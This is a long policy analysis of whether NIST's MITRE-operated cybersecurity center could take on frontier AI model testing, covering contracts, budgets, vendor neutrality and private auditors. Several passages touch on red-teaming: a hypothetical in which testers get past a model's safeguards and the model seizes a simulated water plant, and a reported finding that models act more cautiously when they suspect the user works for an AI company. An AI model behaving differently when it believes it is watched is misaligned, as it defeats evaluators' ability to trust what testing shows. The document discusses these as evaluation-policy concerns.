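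The effects of AI testing may be easier to trace than those of most practice guides. If a tester reports a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix it and the tester can try again. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding vulnerabilities in their models. An AI center could record how many flaws it reported and how many the developers fixed, and have outsiders check the record. NIST could require this in the first task order, when it would cost very little, so that it wouldn't have to guess at the center's value ten years later.

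### Slow guides and aging products

The most serious complaint about the guides is that they take too long. The zero trust guide took more than five years, although companies could read a first draft after a little over two. That pace may be good enough for a company redesigning its network, which can take years anyway. It would be far too slow for AI evaluations, because a developer may have replaced a model several times before the first draft appeared. NIST's own testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 in a week, so the agency can move much faster when it isn't coordinating two dozen vendors.

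The guides also go out of date, because they rely on particular products. SP 1800-19 names one supplier, VMware, in its title, and a company that used a different supplier would have to work out how to adapt the instructions. SP 1800-17 is about securing online shopping with Universal Second Factor, a login standard whose designers have since moved on to passkeys. Volume C probably goes out of date fastest, since a single software update can make its instructions wrong.

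NIST's answer is to base the designs on published standards and explain what each part has to do, so that an engineer can replace a product without discarding the whole design. That is a fair answer for Volumes A and B, but it loses much of the advantage of step-by-step instructions. NIST could keep Volume C useful for longer by revising it regularly, but the center's engineers would then have less time for new guides.

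Participating vendors also gain some publicity. They can tell customers that engineers used their products to build NIST's example, even though NIST states in the guide that it does not endorse the products. NIST invites any interested organization to apply, which is fairer than choosing partners privately. But this still favors large companies, because a small firm may not be able to spare an engineer for years of regular calls.

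### Staff and budget cuts in 2025 and 2026

NIST has fewer staff to direct the center's work. It had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through early retirement, other voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*. By early 2026 the total was more than 700. The Information Technology Laboratory, which includes the NCCoE, had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The figures do not show how many of the 89 worked at the NCCoE.

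In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programs by 17 percent from their 2024 level and eliminating 556 positions, many of them already vacant. It expected cybersecurity spending to fall because so many staff had left in 2025. Congress cut the laboratory programs by only about $13 million, to $843.9 million. NIST said in its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) that it would protect cybersecurity and make the savings elsewhere.

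The NCCoE kept working. In early 2026 NIST published a portfolio of the center's active projects and held a webinar about it. The three guides that NIST finished between June and November 2025 are weak evidence that the cuts did no harm, because most of the work on them probably came before the staff left. Because the projects last for years, any damage would show up later, as guides that NIST finished late or never started.

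The administration has requested $85 million for cybersecurity and privacy in 2027, down from $88 million in 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the cut at 5 percent after adjusting for inflation. The request keeps all 199 federal positions and cuts spending on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, so MITRE could lose work. The request would also add 34 positions for AI.

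The NCF's spending rose by about a quarter, to $29.6 million, in fiscal year 2025, when NIST lost hundreds of its own employees. NIST had probably placed many of the orders before the cuts, so it may not have been deliberately shifting work from federal staff to contractors. But the cuts left fewer officials to supervise more contract work. That would be more dangerous at an AI center, where mistakes are harder to spot.

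An FFRDC's legal status also doesn't protect it from cuts. In the same year, spending fell by 24 percent at the center MITRE runs for the Medicare agency, by 28 percent at the one mainly for the tax and veterans' agencies, and by 36 percent at one for the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE may be able to move some staff to its other centers. But an AI researcher who joined an outside laboratory for the job security would depend on its sponsor's budget almost as much as a civil servant does.

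## AI work done under the MITRE contract

The AI work NIST has bought from MITRE under the NCF contract helps organizations use AI and defend themselves against it. NIST leaves testing frontier models to its own staff. The largest AI order known to fall under the contract, for $9.9 million, is the closest the NCF has come to a trial as an AI center. The order ran for a year, and neither NIST nor MITRE appears to have published any results.

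### Attacks on AI and the Cyber AI Profile

AI systems are open to attacks that ordinary software is not, such as corrupted training data and hidden instructions. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies these attacks and describes defenses against them. Shared terms are useful because two teams can't compare results if they use the same word for different attacks.

NIST's staff are writing guidance called "overlays", which are sets of security measures for particular uses of AI, and they use the taxonomy to identify the attacks that each overlay has to cover. But NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) reports that participants in NIST's working sessions on AI and cybersecurity still complained that there was no common taxonomy. Publishing a vocabulary, like publishing a practice guide, doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

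MITRE's role is clearer in the Cyber AI Profile, an NCCoE project that adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. At the workshop on January 14, 2026, NIST's Katerina Megas introduced the project and MITRE's Julie Snyder presented the preliminary draft. The draft covers securing an organization's own AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each goal in the framework, it suggests what to consider in these three areas and proposes a priority from 1 to 3.

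A hospital that already follows the framework and controls who can log in to its systems might use the Profile to also limit what an AI agent can do with a nurse's login, use AI to notice logins at odd hours, and train its help desk to refuse a password reset to a caller with a cloned voice. The Profile's priorities matter because security chiefs had told NIST that they already had a full workload and needed help deciding what to do first.

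NIST published a concept paper for the Profile in February 2025 and had a preliminary draft within a year, while the zero trust project took more than two years to produce a first draft. The Profile was probably faster in part because nobody had to build anything for it. NIST still planned a fuller public draft and another workshop before the final version.

The NCCoE has also built a chatbot, which Daniel Lee of MITRE presented at the workshop. It finds relevant passages in the center's own publications and has a language model answer from those passages alone. The NCCoE built it initially for its own staff, who have many guides to search. The project is small and sensible, but many companies have built something similar, and it provides little evidence that MITRE's NCF staff could find a dangerous ability in a new model.

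### The two AI Economic Security Centers

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced a $20 million award to MITRE for two AI centers. One is the AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity. The other is the AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats, which covers services such as electricity, water and hospitals. Both are supposed to develop AI agents and get American industry to use them. NIST said it would rely on existing resources.

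The manufacturing center works on robots that operate under human supervision, especially for factories that make many different products in small numbers. The infrastructure center works on agents that detect an attack and repair the damage much faster than people could. MITRE said the centers would use its AI laboratory, its computing facility for federal AI projects and its public tools, which include ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. A new operator would have to build or buy much of this.

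NIST bought the infrastructure center through a $9,885,000 task order under the NCF contract, according to HigherGov. Starbridge, a company that compiles government purchasing records, dates the order to September 19, 2025. The order covered work in Rockville from October 30, 2025, to October 29, 2026, so the center had been open for almost two months when NIST announced it.

HigherGov estimates that the order would pay for the equivalent of 52 full-time workers, or about $190,000 per worker. Its estimate for the order supporting the CVE list of software flaws comes to almost exactly the same amount per worker, so the website probably calculates both headcounts from the price. The real team could be much smaller if some of the money went on computing or expensive specialists.

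NIST and MITRE had given themselves more than one year to meet their goals. MITRE's Brian Abe said the goal was to have an exponential impact on manufacturing and infrastructure security within three years, according to CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*. In a January presentation, NIST gave a timeline of three to four years for a significant effect on industry.

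NIST committed the full price at the start and did not include an option for a second year. To keep the center going after October 2026, it would have had to extend the order or place another. If MITRE had money left in October, the contracting officer could have moved the end date without adding more. NIST does not appear to have announced a renewal for either center, but it probably meant to continue, since in August it described two-year projects at both.

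### Whether the manufacturing center uses the same contract

NIST probably used the NCF contract for the manufacturing center too, but the public records don't prove it. Starbridge lists a NIST order of September 11, 2025, called "AI Manufacturing Productivity Cybersecurity Support Services". NIST issued an order to MITRE that day, which is very likely the same one. The listed order's reference number is also in the same series as the infrastructure order's. If the manufacturing and infrastructure orders account for the whole $20 million, the manufacturing center cost about $10.1 million.

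The reference number is weak evidence about the contract, though, because NIST uses the same series for other suppliers. One order in the series, for work on cybersecurity and AI resources, went to Cyberesi Consulting Group after a competition among small businesses, according to HigherGov. NIST also hires MITRE under at least one other contract, which it used in February 2026 for a two-year order worth up to $1.8 million for the "AIFAD project," according to HigherGov.

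Whether the order involves security work matters because the NCF is supposed to be a cybersecurity center. HigherGov gives the contract's purpose as running an FFRDC to support the NCCoE. Making factories more productive is a different job from protecting them from hackers. The word "cybersecurity" in the order's title may describe real security work, or officials may have used it to fit the order under the contract.

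If NIST did use the contract for manufacturing, it interpreted the center's mission very loosely. That would make it easier to add AI testing to the NCF without founding a new center. It would also make it harder to keep a center focused on AI testing, since its sponsor could later add other work in the same way.

### Drones, cyberattacks and the Genesis Mission

In August 2026, NIST announced that both centers would contribute to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The program is much larger than the NCF. More than 15 agencies are taking part, with over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). NIST joined through an agreement with the Energy Department and described each center's work as a two-year sprint.

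The manufacturing center has started a project on drones for civilian and military use. According to NIST, the goal is to use AI to increase production capabilities tenfold in two years. A specific target is a welcome change from the practice guides, whose effects NIST has rarely measured. But NIST did not give a starting figure, so the target could mean going from 10 drones a month to 100, which would be a good demonstration in one workshop, or from 10,000 to 100,000, which would matter to the whole industry.

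The infrastructure center's project has no such target. Its agents are supposed to find and fix cyberthreats very quickly in power grids, water plants, telephone networks, banks and hospitals. NIST could measure how long an agent takes to notice an intruder, but it would also have to count false alarms. If an agent shut down a water plant's pumps because an engineer had logged in from a new laptop, it might do more harm than most intruders.

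This project is also an odd fit for the Genesis Mission. NIST connected it to the program's challenges on protecting the country from emerging threats, but in July the White House listed three challenges under that heading, one on biological threats and two on nuclear weapons and materials. NIST may have had other challenges in mind, or it may have attached work it was already doing to a program the president liked.

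In the August announcement, NIST reported that the drone project had begun but gave no results from either center. It is too early to hold that against MITRE, because the two years would not end until the fall of 2027 even if they began when NIST placed the orders. But the one-year infrastructure order has ended, so NIST should at least be able to say what it got for $9.9 million.

### What outside experts wanted from the centers

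NIST did not name specific projects when it announced the centers, but experts reporters consulted suggested some, and two of them wanted work on reliability. Andrew Lohn, a Georgetown University researcher and former White House official, told Cybersecurity Dive that engineers design today's systems assuming that machines are dependable and people make mistakes, but that AI makes mistakes too, often different ones from a person's. He wanted the centers to find the AI equivalent of speed bumps and cockpit alarms, which limit the damage when a driver or pilot makes a mistake.

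Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, wanted the infrastructure center to test AI at the point where people work with it. A model might do well on a benchmark and still mislead a tired operator in a power company's control room. Reese argued that most tests measure a model's performance and far too few measure safety. Reese is also chief operating officer of Optica Labs, which stress-tests AI, and so has a commercial interest in more testing, but the complaint is reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' laboratory memo makes a similar complaint, that current tests predict real use badly.

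Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio worried more about who would be involved, telling CyberScoop that technologists too often build such centers for one another and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. The NCCoE's history partly supports this worry, since a utility has less to gain from joining a project than a vendor does. MITRE promised to work with industry partners, and it could address Barlet's objection by having a few utilities choose the problems and try out the agents.

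Most of the people CyberScoop consulted supported the general idea. This is mildly encouraging, but some of them worked for security companies that might hope to take part, and it is easy to support a center before it has reported that anyone's product doesn't work.

### Technology evaluations and frontier model tests

NIST said that the two centers would develop "technology evaluations", but it did not hire MITRE to test frontier models. In the same announcement, NIST described evaluating American and foreign AI systems as the job of CAISI, which already had voluntary agreements with the developers.

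The two kinds of test have different purposes. To help a power company decide whether to install an agent, an engineer at the infrastructure center might give the agent a recording of the company's network traffic, with some real attacks mixed in, and count how many of the attacks it caught. A tester at CAISI might give an unreleased model a hacker's tools and see whether it could break into the same network, which would help the government decide how much danger the model posed.

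The same model could undergo both tests, but MITRE's engineers can do the first with any product on the market and switch to another if a vendor withdraws. CAISI's testers can't substitute another model for an unreleased one, so they depend on its developer to lend it to them. The infrastructure center can therefore do its job well without showing whether AI developers would trust MITRE with their secrets.

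NIST also gave much of the work on evaluation methods to its own laboratories. In its January plan, it called the laboratories the "hub" and the two centers the "spokes". The hub would build test facilities and write guidelines for evaluating AI, while the spokes would develop and test technology with private companies. This resembles the usual division of labor at the NCCoE.

By January 2026 CAISI had tested 14 American models before their release, according to NIST. It had also reported security flaws to three leading American AI companies, which fixed them all, and OpenAI publicly credited CAISI with finding one. This record looks better than the one in the developers' later safety documents, where they credited CAISI with no discoveries. NIST already had people doing this work, which helps explain why it didn't give the job to MITRE.

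According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST introduced another kind of evaluation in July 2026, a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Its name resembles the "technology evaluations" that NIST expects from the two centers, but that is no reason to think MITRE runs the platform.

### How far the contract reaches

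The infrastructure order shows that NIST can buy a fairly large AI project from MITRE under a contract signed in 2014. NIST placed the order about two months after the release of the AI Action Plan, which the center was meant to help carry out. Founding a new FFRDC would have taken far longer. HigherGov lists the order as awarded through full and open competition, which must refer to the original competition for the contract, because only MITRE could have received the order.

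NIST could probably also use the contract for some frontier model tests, such as measuring whether a model can break into a computer network, because that is cybersecurity work. Measuring whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen falls outside cybersecurity, so an order for that would stretch the contract further than the infrastructure center did. NIST might end up with one operator for hacking tests and another for biology tests, though the two would share much of the equipment and some of the methods.

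NIST found $20 million for MITRE's two centers without waiting for new money from Congress. That weakens one reason to doubt that the government would pay for an outside laboratory, which is that CAISI's budget stayed at about $10 million a year and might show that nobody wanted to spend more on AI testing in any form. But officials may have preferred to fund work on drones and power grids rather than safety tests. In that case, a testing laboratory of any legal form would have the same trouble getting money as CAISI.

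Nobody can yet tell from these orders whether MITRE would be good at testing frontier models, because NIST has not asked it to test them under this contract. If the infrastructure center succeeds, that would be evidence that MITRE's staff understand AI agents and can work with industry, but weaker evidence that they could find a danger that a model's developer had missed.

NIST could get better evidence with one small order. MITRE's engineers could repeat an evaluation of a commercially available model's hacking ability that NIST's own testers had already finished. MITRE would not see the earlier results, and the federal testers could then compare the two reports and look into any differences. No developer would have to share a secret, and NIST would learn whether MITRE could do the work before asking anyone to lend MITRE an unreleased model.

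## Whether neutrality among cybersecurity vendors carries over to testing AI developers

Even if MITRE's engineers proved good at testing frontier models, developers would still have to trust them with unreleased ones, and the public would have to believe their reports. NIST chose an FFRDC for cybersecurity largely because it expected a nonprofit operator to treat all vendors alike. Such neutrality would help an AI center too, but under its agreements with vendors, the NCCoE doesn't have to grade their products. An AI center would have to report unfavorable results about a few powerful companies, sometimes when the government would rather keep quiet.

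### The objections of 2013 and 2014

NIST received comments on its plan for the center from 46 people and organizations, and only three opposed it. Such little opposition is weak evidence that the plan was sound, because most of the others had questions about the contract and many of them probably hoped to bid for it. The three opponents made some good points.

Two commenters argued that hundreds of private firms could do the work. NIST accepted that such firms might have the technical skill, but replied that a company motivated by profit and future business would be less objective than the operator of a federally funded research and development center. This concern is fair for a company that sells firewalls, but less convincing for a firm that only does research for the government, and nonprofits also want future business.

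Two commenters thought NIST could manage conflicts of interest with its existing tools, for example by making a contractor sell the part of its business that created the conflict. NIST preferred to prevent conflicts from arising. It pointed out that the operator might see the intellectual property of many competing companies at once, and could misuse it if the operator had its own stake in the market. This is NIST's best argument, and it applies even more strongly to AI. An engineer who had studied unreleased models from both OpenAI and Google would know things about each company that the other would want to know.

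Another objection was that NIST had not shown that existing contracts or research centers were inadequate. NIST replied that it had reviewed all 40 FFRDCs then in existence, and that only the Software Engineering Institute mentioned cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement. NIST rejected the institute as too narrow because its mission was to improve how organizations buy, build and maintain software, while NIST wanted help getting industry to adopt security products already on the market.

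Searching mission statements is a crude way to find out what engineers can do, because it misses any center that does security work under a broader mission. NIST later hired MITRE, which already operated other FFRDCs, so the people NIST needed may not have been so hard to find. A Commerce official who searched the same way for a center that tests frontier models would probably find none, but that would be weak evidence that no existing center could do the work.

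Apart from cost, the remaining objections were about the plan's details. Two commenters found the center's purpose unclear, and one expected many qualified firms to respond if NIST published a draft request for proposals. NIST promised to publish a draft that described the work more precisely.

In NIST's summary, the argument about neutrality is only about whether the operator would favor one company over another. Nobody seems to have asked whether the operator could stand up to a company that disliked its findings, or to NIST itself. Those questions matter a great deal for a center that tests AI, though they hardly mattered for one that would demonstrate security products.

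### How the NCCoE keeps vendors on equal terms

The NCCoE normally recruits vendors through open invitations like the one for the zero trust project, according to its *Collaborate with Us*. In a 2020 project notice, NIST said it would accept companies first come, first served within each product category, with no priority for companies in its long-term partnership program. NIST (2025) defended its standard template for companies' letters of interest as a way to keep the invitations open and judge every letter on the same basis.

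These rules leave officials little room for favoritism, though they give an advantage to companies that read the Federal Register promptly. An AI center could not use them to choose which models to test, because it would need the most capable ones, and the developer of the most dangerous model might be the last to volunteer.

Each vendor then signs a CRADA with NIST. An example agreement that the NCCoE posted in 2022 requires every vendor on a project to accept identical terms. If NIST changes the terms, it must change them for everyone. The vendors may not take apart one another's products, and neither they nor NIST may patent what they invent together. NIST contributes no money, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

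An AI center could easily copy the cybersecurity center's practice of giving every company the same terms. NIST has negotiated separately with AI developers, so one company cannot easily tell whether a rival got a better deal. With a single published agreement for all of them, each developer could see that its rivals had the same terms.

The NCCoE's other protections would be harder to copy. In the example agreement, NIST says it does not evaluate commercial products and will not endorse any that it uses. A vendor may advertise its part in a project, but if it uses NIST's preapproved wording, it must include that disclaimer. The finished guide names the products without ranking them. NIST can therefore stay on good terms with rival vendors by never saying which product is better, but an AI tester can't avoid such judgments if it has to say which models are dangerous.

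The agreement protects trade secrets mainly by keeping them out of the project. NIST and the vendor agree not to disclose proprietary information to each other. MITRE's engineers can install and configure a finished product much as a customer would, without seeing how its maker designed it. In 2014 NIST stressed the danger of an operator learning many companies' secrets. That danger should rarely arise under this agreement, though some projects may have had different terms. MITRE's good relations with vendors are therefore weak evidence that AI developers could trust it with their secrets.

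The agreement also leaves the vendor with most of the risk. NIST accepts no responsibility for its contractors' conduct, and neither side can claim lost profits from the other. These terms may not bother a company lending software that anyone can buy, but they would matter a great deal to an AI developer if a contractor's carelessness let someone steal a model that was very expensive to train.

NIST has another kind of CRADA that might suit AI developers better. Under its general rules, NIST can protect a company's proprietary information, and information that the project generates, from disclosure for up to five years. But the information the project generates could include the test results, so an AI center would need an agreement that kept the model's design secret without hiding what the model could do.

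### Demonstrating a product and testing a model

| | Practice guide | Frontier model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the company lends | A commercial product | A model that may be unreleased, sometimes with its safeguards off |
| Who plans the tests | The project team, using demonstration plans and scripts from the vendors | The testers, who may keep their questions secret |
| Good result for the company | Its product appears in a working design | The testers find little danger |
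| Bad result for the company | The team leaves its product out | The testers report a serious danger |
| If the company withdraws | Another vendor can often take its place | Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model |

The NCCoE treats vendors equally mostly by giving them the same invitation and the same agreement. In AI testing, two developers can sign identical agreements and still get unequal treatment. If testers spend ten days trying to get past one model's safeguards and succeed on the ninth, but spend only five days on a rival's model, the rival's may look safer merely because they stopped sooner. Testers would have to set the time, tools and number of attempts in advance, or at least report them.

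The small number of frontier developers also puts pressure on the testers. A security project can continue if one of two dozen vendors leaves, but if one of five or six AI developers stops providing its models, the testers can no longer test a large part of the field. They would therefore have a reason to soften a report even if no developer had ever paid them. This pressure applies equally to companies, nonprofits, and any government office that relies on voluntary access.

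### One bad finding under each arrangement

Suppose engineers at the NCCoE are building a zero trust network, and one vendor's product lets an infected laptop read the payroll records. They tell the vendor, whose staff are working on the project. The vendor corrects the software or suggests a different setting, and the team tests again until the laptop can't reach the records. If the vendor won't help, the team can use another product. The published guide describes the version that worked. Readers may never learn about the failure, but they get a safe design, and the vendor has a strong incentive to fix the product for its other customers.

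Suppose NIST runs an AI center the same way, and a developer lends it a model due for release in three weeks. MITRE's engineers find that the model takes control of a simulated water plant in three of ten attempts. The developer objects that a real plant has better defenses and that the model's safeguards will stop customers from trying. The engineers test the safeguards for four more days and get past them twice.

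MITRE reports this to NIST, whose experts check the logs and tell the developer and the White House. The developer might strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test. It might also release the model on schedule, because neither NIST nor MITRE can forbid it. If the agreement let the developer withdraw on 30 days' notice, as the NCCoE's does, the developer couldn't withdraw before its planned release, but it could keep MITRE from seeing its next model.

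NIST would then have to decide whether to warn the people who run water plants. A warning detailed enough to be useful to them could also help an attacker. The developer would probably argue that any public warning was unfair while its rivals' models remained untested. MITRE would have reason to choose its words carefully, because it would want to keep both its contract and its access to models.

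Many findings would be easier to handle, like the security flaws that American AI companies fixed after CAISI reported them. The difficult findings are those with no quick fix, where the developer's only safe choice is to delay a valuable product. To prepare for these, an AI center could agree with every developer, before any test, on a deadline for responding and on which details the developer could ask the center to leave out. The NCCoE has had little need for such rules, so an AI center would have to write its own.

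### Who would decide what to publish

A center can be independent of the companies without being independent of its sponsor. When NIST first announced its plan in 2013, it wanted the operator to maintain "objectivity, and independence" but also to "recognize Government objectives as its own objectives". These requirements are compatible when the government wants hospitals to protect their infusion pumps, but they can conflict when it wants both to know about dangerous models and to see American AI companies succeed. President Trump wanted both in 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that less than two weeks before signing the June order on AI, he had postponed a White House ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological edge.

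At the NCCoE, NIST decides what to publish, and the example CRADA gives contractors no right to publish anything themselves. If the NCF contract has the same confidentiality clause as NIST's 2017 cybersecurity contracts, an official can also stop MITRE from releasing its own results.

So MITRE probably could not have published tests of leading American models in the summer of 2026, after officials had told CAISI to halt its own reports. It could have tested a publicly available model with its own money and published the results, but publishing what its sponsor wanted kept quiet would have been a considerable risk. Its managers might have protested in private, but readers would still not have seen the report.

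NIST could give an AI center more freedom by writing it into the agreement. For example, the center could have the right to publish a report after 60 days unless the head of NIST identified, in writing, the passages that would endanger security. Officials could still withhold a dangerous detail, but they could not withhold a whole report because it was awkward. Such a clause would not let the center publish a classified report, so Mingyan Liu's plan to have defense research centers assess models would do little to inform the public.

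The public may not know what standards the government is using. In September 2026, a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Even an honest outside center could have trouble convincing anyone of its honesty if it worked under a confidential framework.

### MITRE's own ties to AI developers

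MITRE already works with some of the companies it would have to judge. Microsoft and Google Cloud lent products to the zero trust project, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind have agreements with NIST for testing AI models. Helping a company demonstrate a login system gives MITRE little reason to overlook a dangerous model, but MITRE and the company would both want to preserve their existing relationship.

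The two AI Economic Security Centers are a more serious concern because the agents MITRE develops there may well run on models from the leading developers. Suppose one MITRE team spent a year building an agent for power companies, and another team then found that the agent's underlying model was dangerous. The finding would embarrass both MITRE and the model's developer. Even careful managers might ask the second team for another round of checks before sending the report to NIST.

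An FFRDC must be free of conflicts of interest, so before NIST uses MITRE to test models, it should ask about any payments or free computing MITRE receives from AI developers and any joint projects it has with them. NIST should ask about the whole corporation, because some limits on an FFRDC do not necessarily apply to its parent's other units. NIST might then require separate teams and managers for testing, or decide that one of MITRE's projects must end.

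Inventions could cause a smaller conflict of interest. Under the NCCoE's example agreement, a contractor can choose to keep the rights to what it invents, so MITRE could own a testing method that it recommended to the government. NIST could address this by requiring MITRE to license such methods to everyone for free.

The disclosure rule requires MITRE to reveal its affairs to NIST, but not to the public or to a developer whose model it is testing. This is a weakness for AI testing, because a developer that suspected MITRE of favoring a rival would have to rely on NIST's assurance that there was no problem. Publishing a list of MITRE's dealings with AI companies would cost very little and be more persuasive.

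### Private auditors and the White House accord

AI developers have meanwhile promised to hire auditors themselves. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release.
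2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31 and still learn nothing about its models for a year.

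Still, private evaluators can start much sooner than a new FFRDC could. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by October 15, just over two weeks after signing the accord, the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

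METR will publish its results, and it has already shown how a private evaluator can disagree with a developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. The public learned more about how an American developer assesses its models from these reviews than it is likely to learn from a report that NIST can withhold.

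An obvious weakness is that the company chooses the auditor and can replace it. In November 2026, two people from the audit business criticized the accord for setting no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors, and the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warned that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both writers had something to gain, since established audit firms tend to benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. But they are right that a company in a hurry would be tempted to choose the least demanding auditor.

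More than 100 researchers and organization leaders proposed rules of this kind shortly before the accord. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) would bar a developer from owning or governing its evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator would have full editorial control, and its funding would be secure even after an unflattering report. The developer could temporarily redact passages, but only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets. These terms are sensible, although some of the signatories work for groups that do such evaluations and so were partly negotiating on their own behalf.

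An FFRDC would easily satisfy the conditions about money, because NIST would pay MITRE whether or not a developer liked the report. Some private evaluators would find those conditions harder to meet. For example, a consulting firm that also earned fees for installing a developer's models would fail the condition on other business. The FFRDC would do worse on editorial control, because NIST could probably stop MITRE from publishing. An FFRDC therefore protects better than a private nonprofit against pressure from a company, but less well against pressure from the government.

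Evaluators who work inside a company may also lose some detachment. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who go for drinks with the staff start to see them as friends. He also objected to Anthropic's plan to reserve the right to remove sensitive material from auditors' reports, although the company had promised not to remove findings merely for being unfavorable. MITRE's engineers would keep more distance if they tested models in their own building in Rockville. But Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and engineers there would have fewer chances to ask a developer's staff awkward questions.

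Working separately from AI companies might also produce more realistic results. The nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who they think the user is, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to work for an AI company. A model could therefore look a little safer than it is when testers use the company's own systems. A government center could pose as an ordinary customer, though a model might learn to recognize such testers too. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

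Hiring independent staff is a problem for every kind of tester. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR takes no money from frontier developers. But one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An FFRDC would recruit from the same small community, so it would have many of the same personal ties to disclose.

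Private evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR deserves credit for reporting the incidents, but a developer might reasonably prefer to leave an unreleased model in a secure government building.

Commerce could use private auditors and an FFRDC together. The companies' auditors would do the routine work, and the FFRDC would repeat a few of their tests each year without announcing which ones in advance. Auditors would have a good reason to be thorough if they knew the FFRDC might check their work, and the center could stay small. However, developers would have to let a second team examine their models, and the accord doesn't require them to.

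## Start-up time, money, pay and computing

Even a center that only rechecked a few of the private auditors' tests would need a contract, staff and computers before it could begin. Commerce could set up an AI center in less than the 17 months NIST took to set up the NCF, because most of NIST's delay had little to do with the procurement rules.

### How NIST spent 17 months

| Date | Step | Months since first notice |
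|---|---|---|
| April 22, 2013 | First notice | 0 |
| June 21, 2013 | Second notice | 2 |
| July 16, 2013 | Third notice | 3 |
| December 26, 2013 | Partial draft of the request for proposals | 8 |
| January 8 and 10, 2014 | Information day for bidders, then replies to public comments | 9 |
| April 2, 2014 | Formal request for proposals | 11 |
| May 29, 2014 | Deadline for bids | 13 |
| September 19, 2014 | Contract with MITRE, which NIST announced five days later | 17 |
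| July 23, 2015 | First practice guide, in draft | 27 |

NIST issued the three notices in only about three months. In both the second and the third, it expected to ask for proposals that summer, but it didn't ask until the following April. A government shutdown took up part of October, and NIST had 73 comments and questions to answer about the purchase and related matters, but neither seems enough to explain a delay of more than six months.

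Smaller delays followed. In February 2014, NIST expected to issue the formal request in about 16 days (NIST, 2014), but took more than a month. It then gave bidders eight weeks, one more than planned, and spent almost four months choosing among three bids.

If NIST had asked for proposals by the end of September 2013 and taken as long as it did over the later steps, it would have signed the contract about 11 months after the first notice. Commerce might match that time with an AI laboratory, but shouldn't count on it. The Department of Homeland Security announced one of its research centers in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' laboratory memo uses that case to estimate 12 to 18 months from the first notice to full operation.

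NIST also had a head start because the NCCoE already had projects and a building in Rockville. In May 2014, NIST showed bidders a second building and told them that others would renovate it. The operator of an AI laboratory might have to find a building, install computers and secure both before a developer would lend it anything valuable.

The first practice guide appeared in draft ten months after the contract. It showed health care providers how to protect patients' records on phones and tablets, according to NIST's *Comments Requested on Draft Guide for Keeping Medical Information Secure*. The team simulated a medical practice in which a doctor used a mobile device to send referrals and prescriptions, then added commercial security products. O'Brien, Lesser and colleagues (2015), who wrote the draft, included two people from NIST, three from MITRE and two from Ramparts, a Maryland company.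 The final version (O'Brien, Lesser and colleagues, 2018) came out three years later.

Ten months is quick for a new center, but MITRE probably joined a project that was well under way. NIST had been building health care partnerships since 2012. A new AI laboratory could get a similar head start if NIST's own testers handed over some half-finished evaluations.

### A new order instead of a new center

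NIST can move much faster under its existing contract. It placed the order for its AI center on critical infrastructure about two months after the release of the AI Action Plan, and work began six weeks later. A testing order might take longer, because developers would have to agree to let MITRE see their models, but it would still take months rather than a year and a half.

Developers release important models far more often than agencies open research centers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and NIST evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the end of July, NIST had also reported on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Those are four notable models in four months, not counting any from OpenAI or Google. At that rate, developers would release about 17 while Commerce set up a laboratory.

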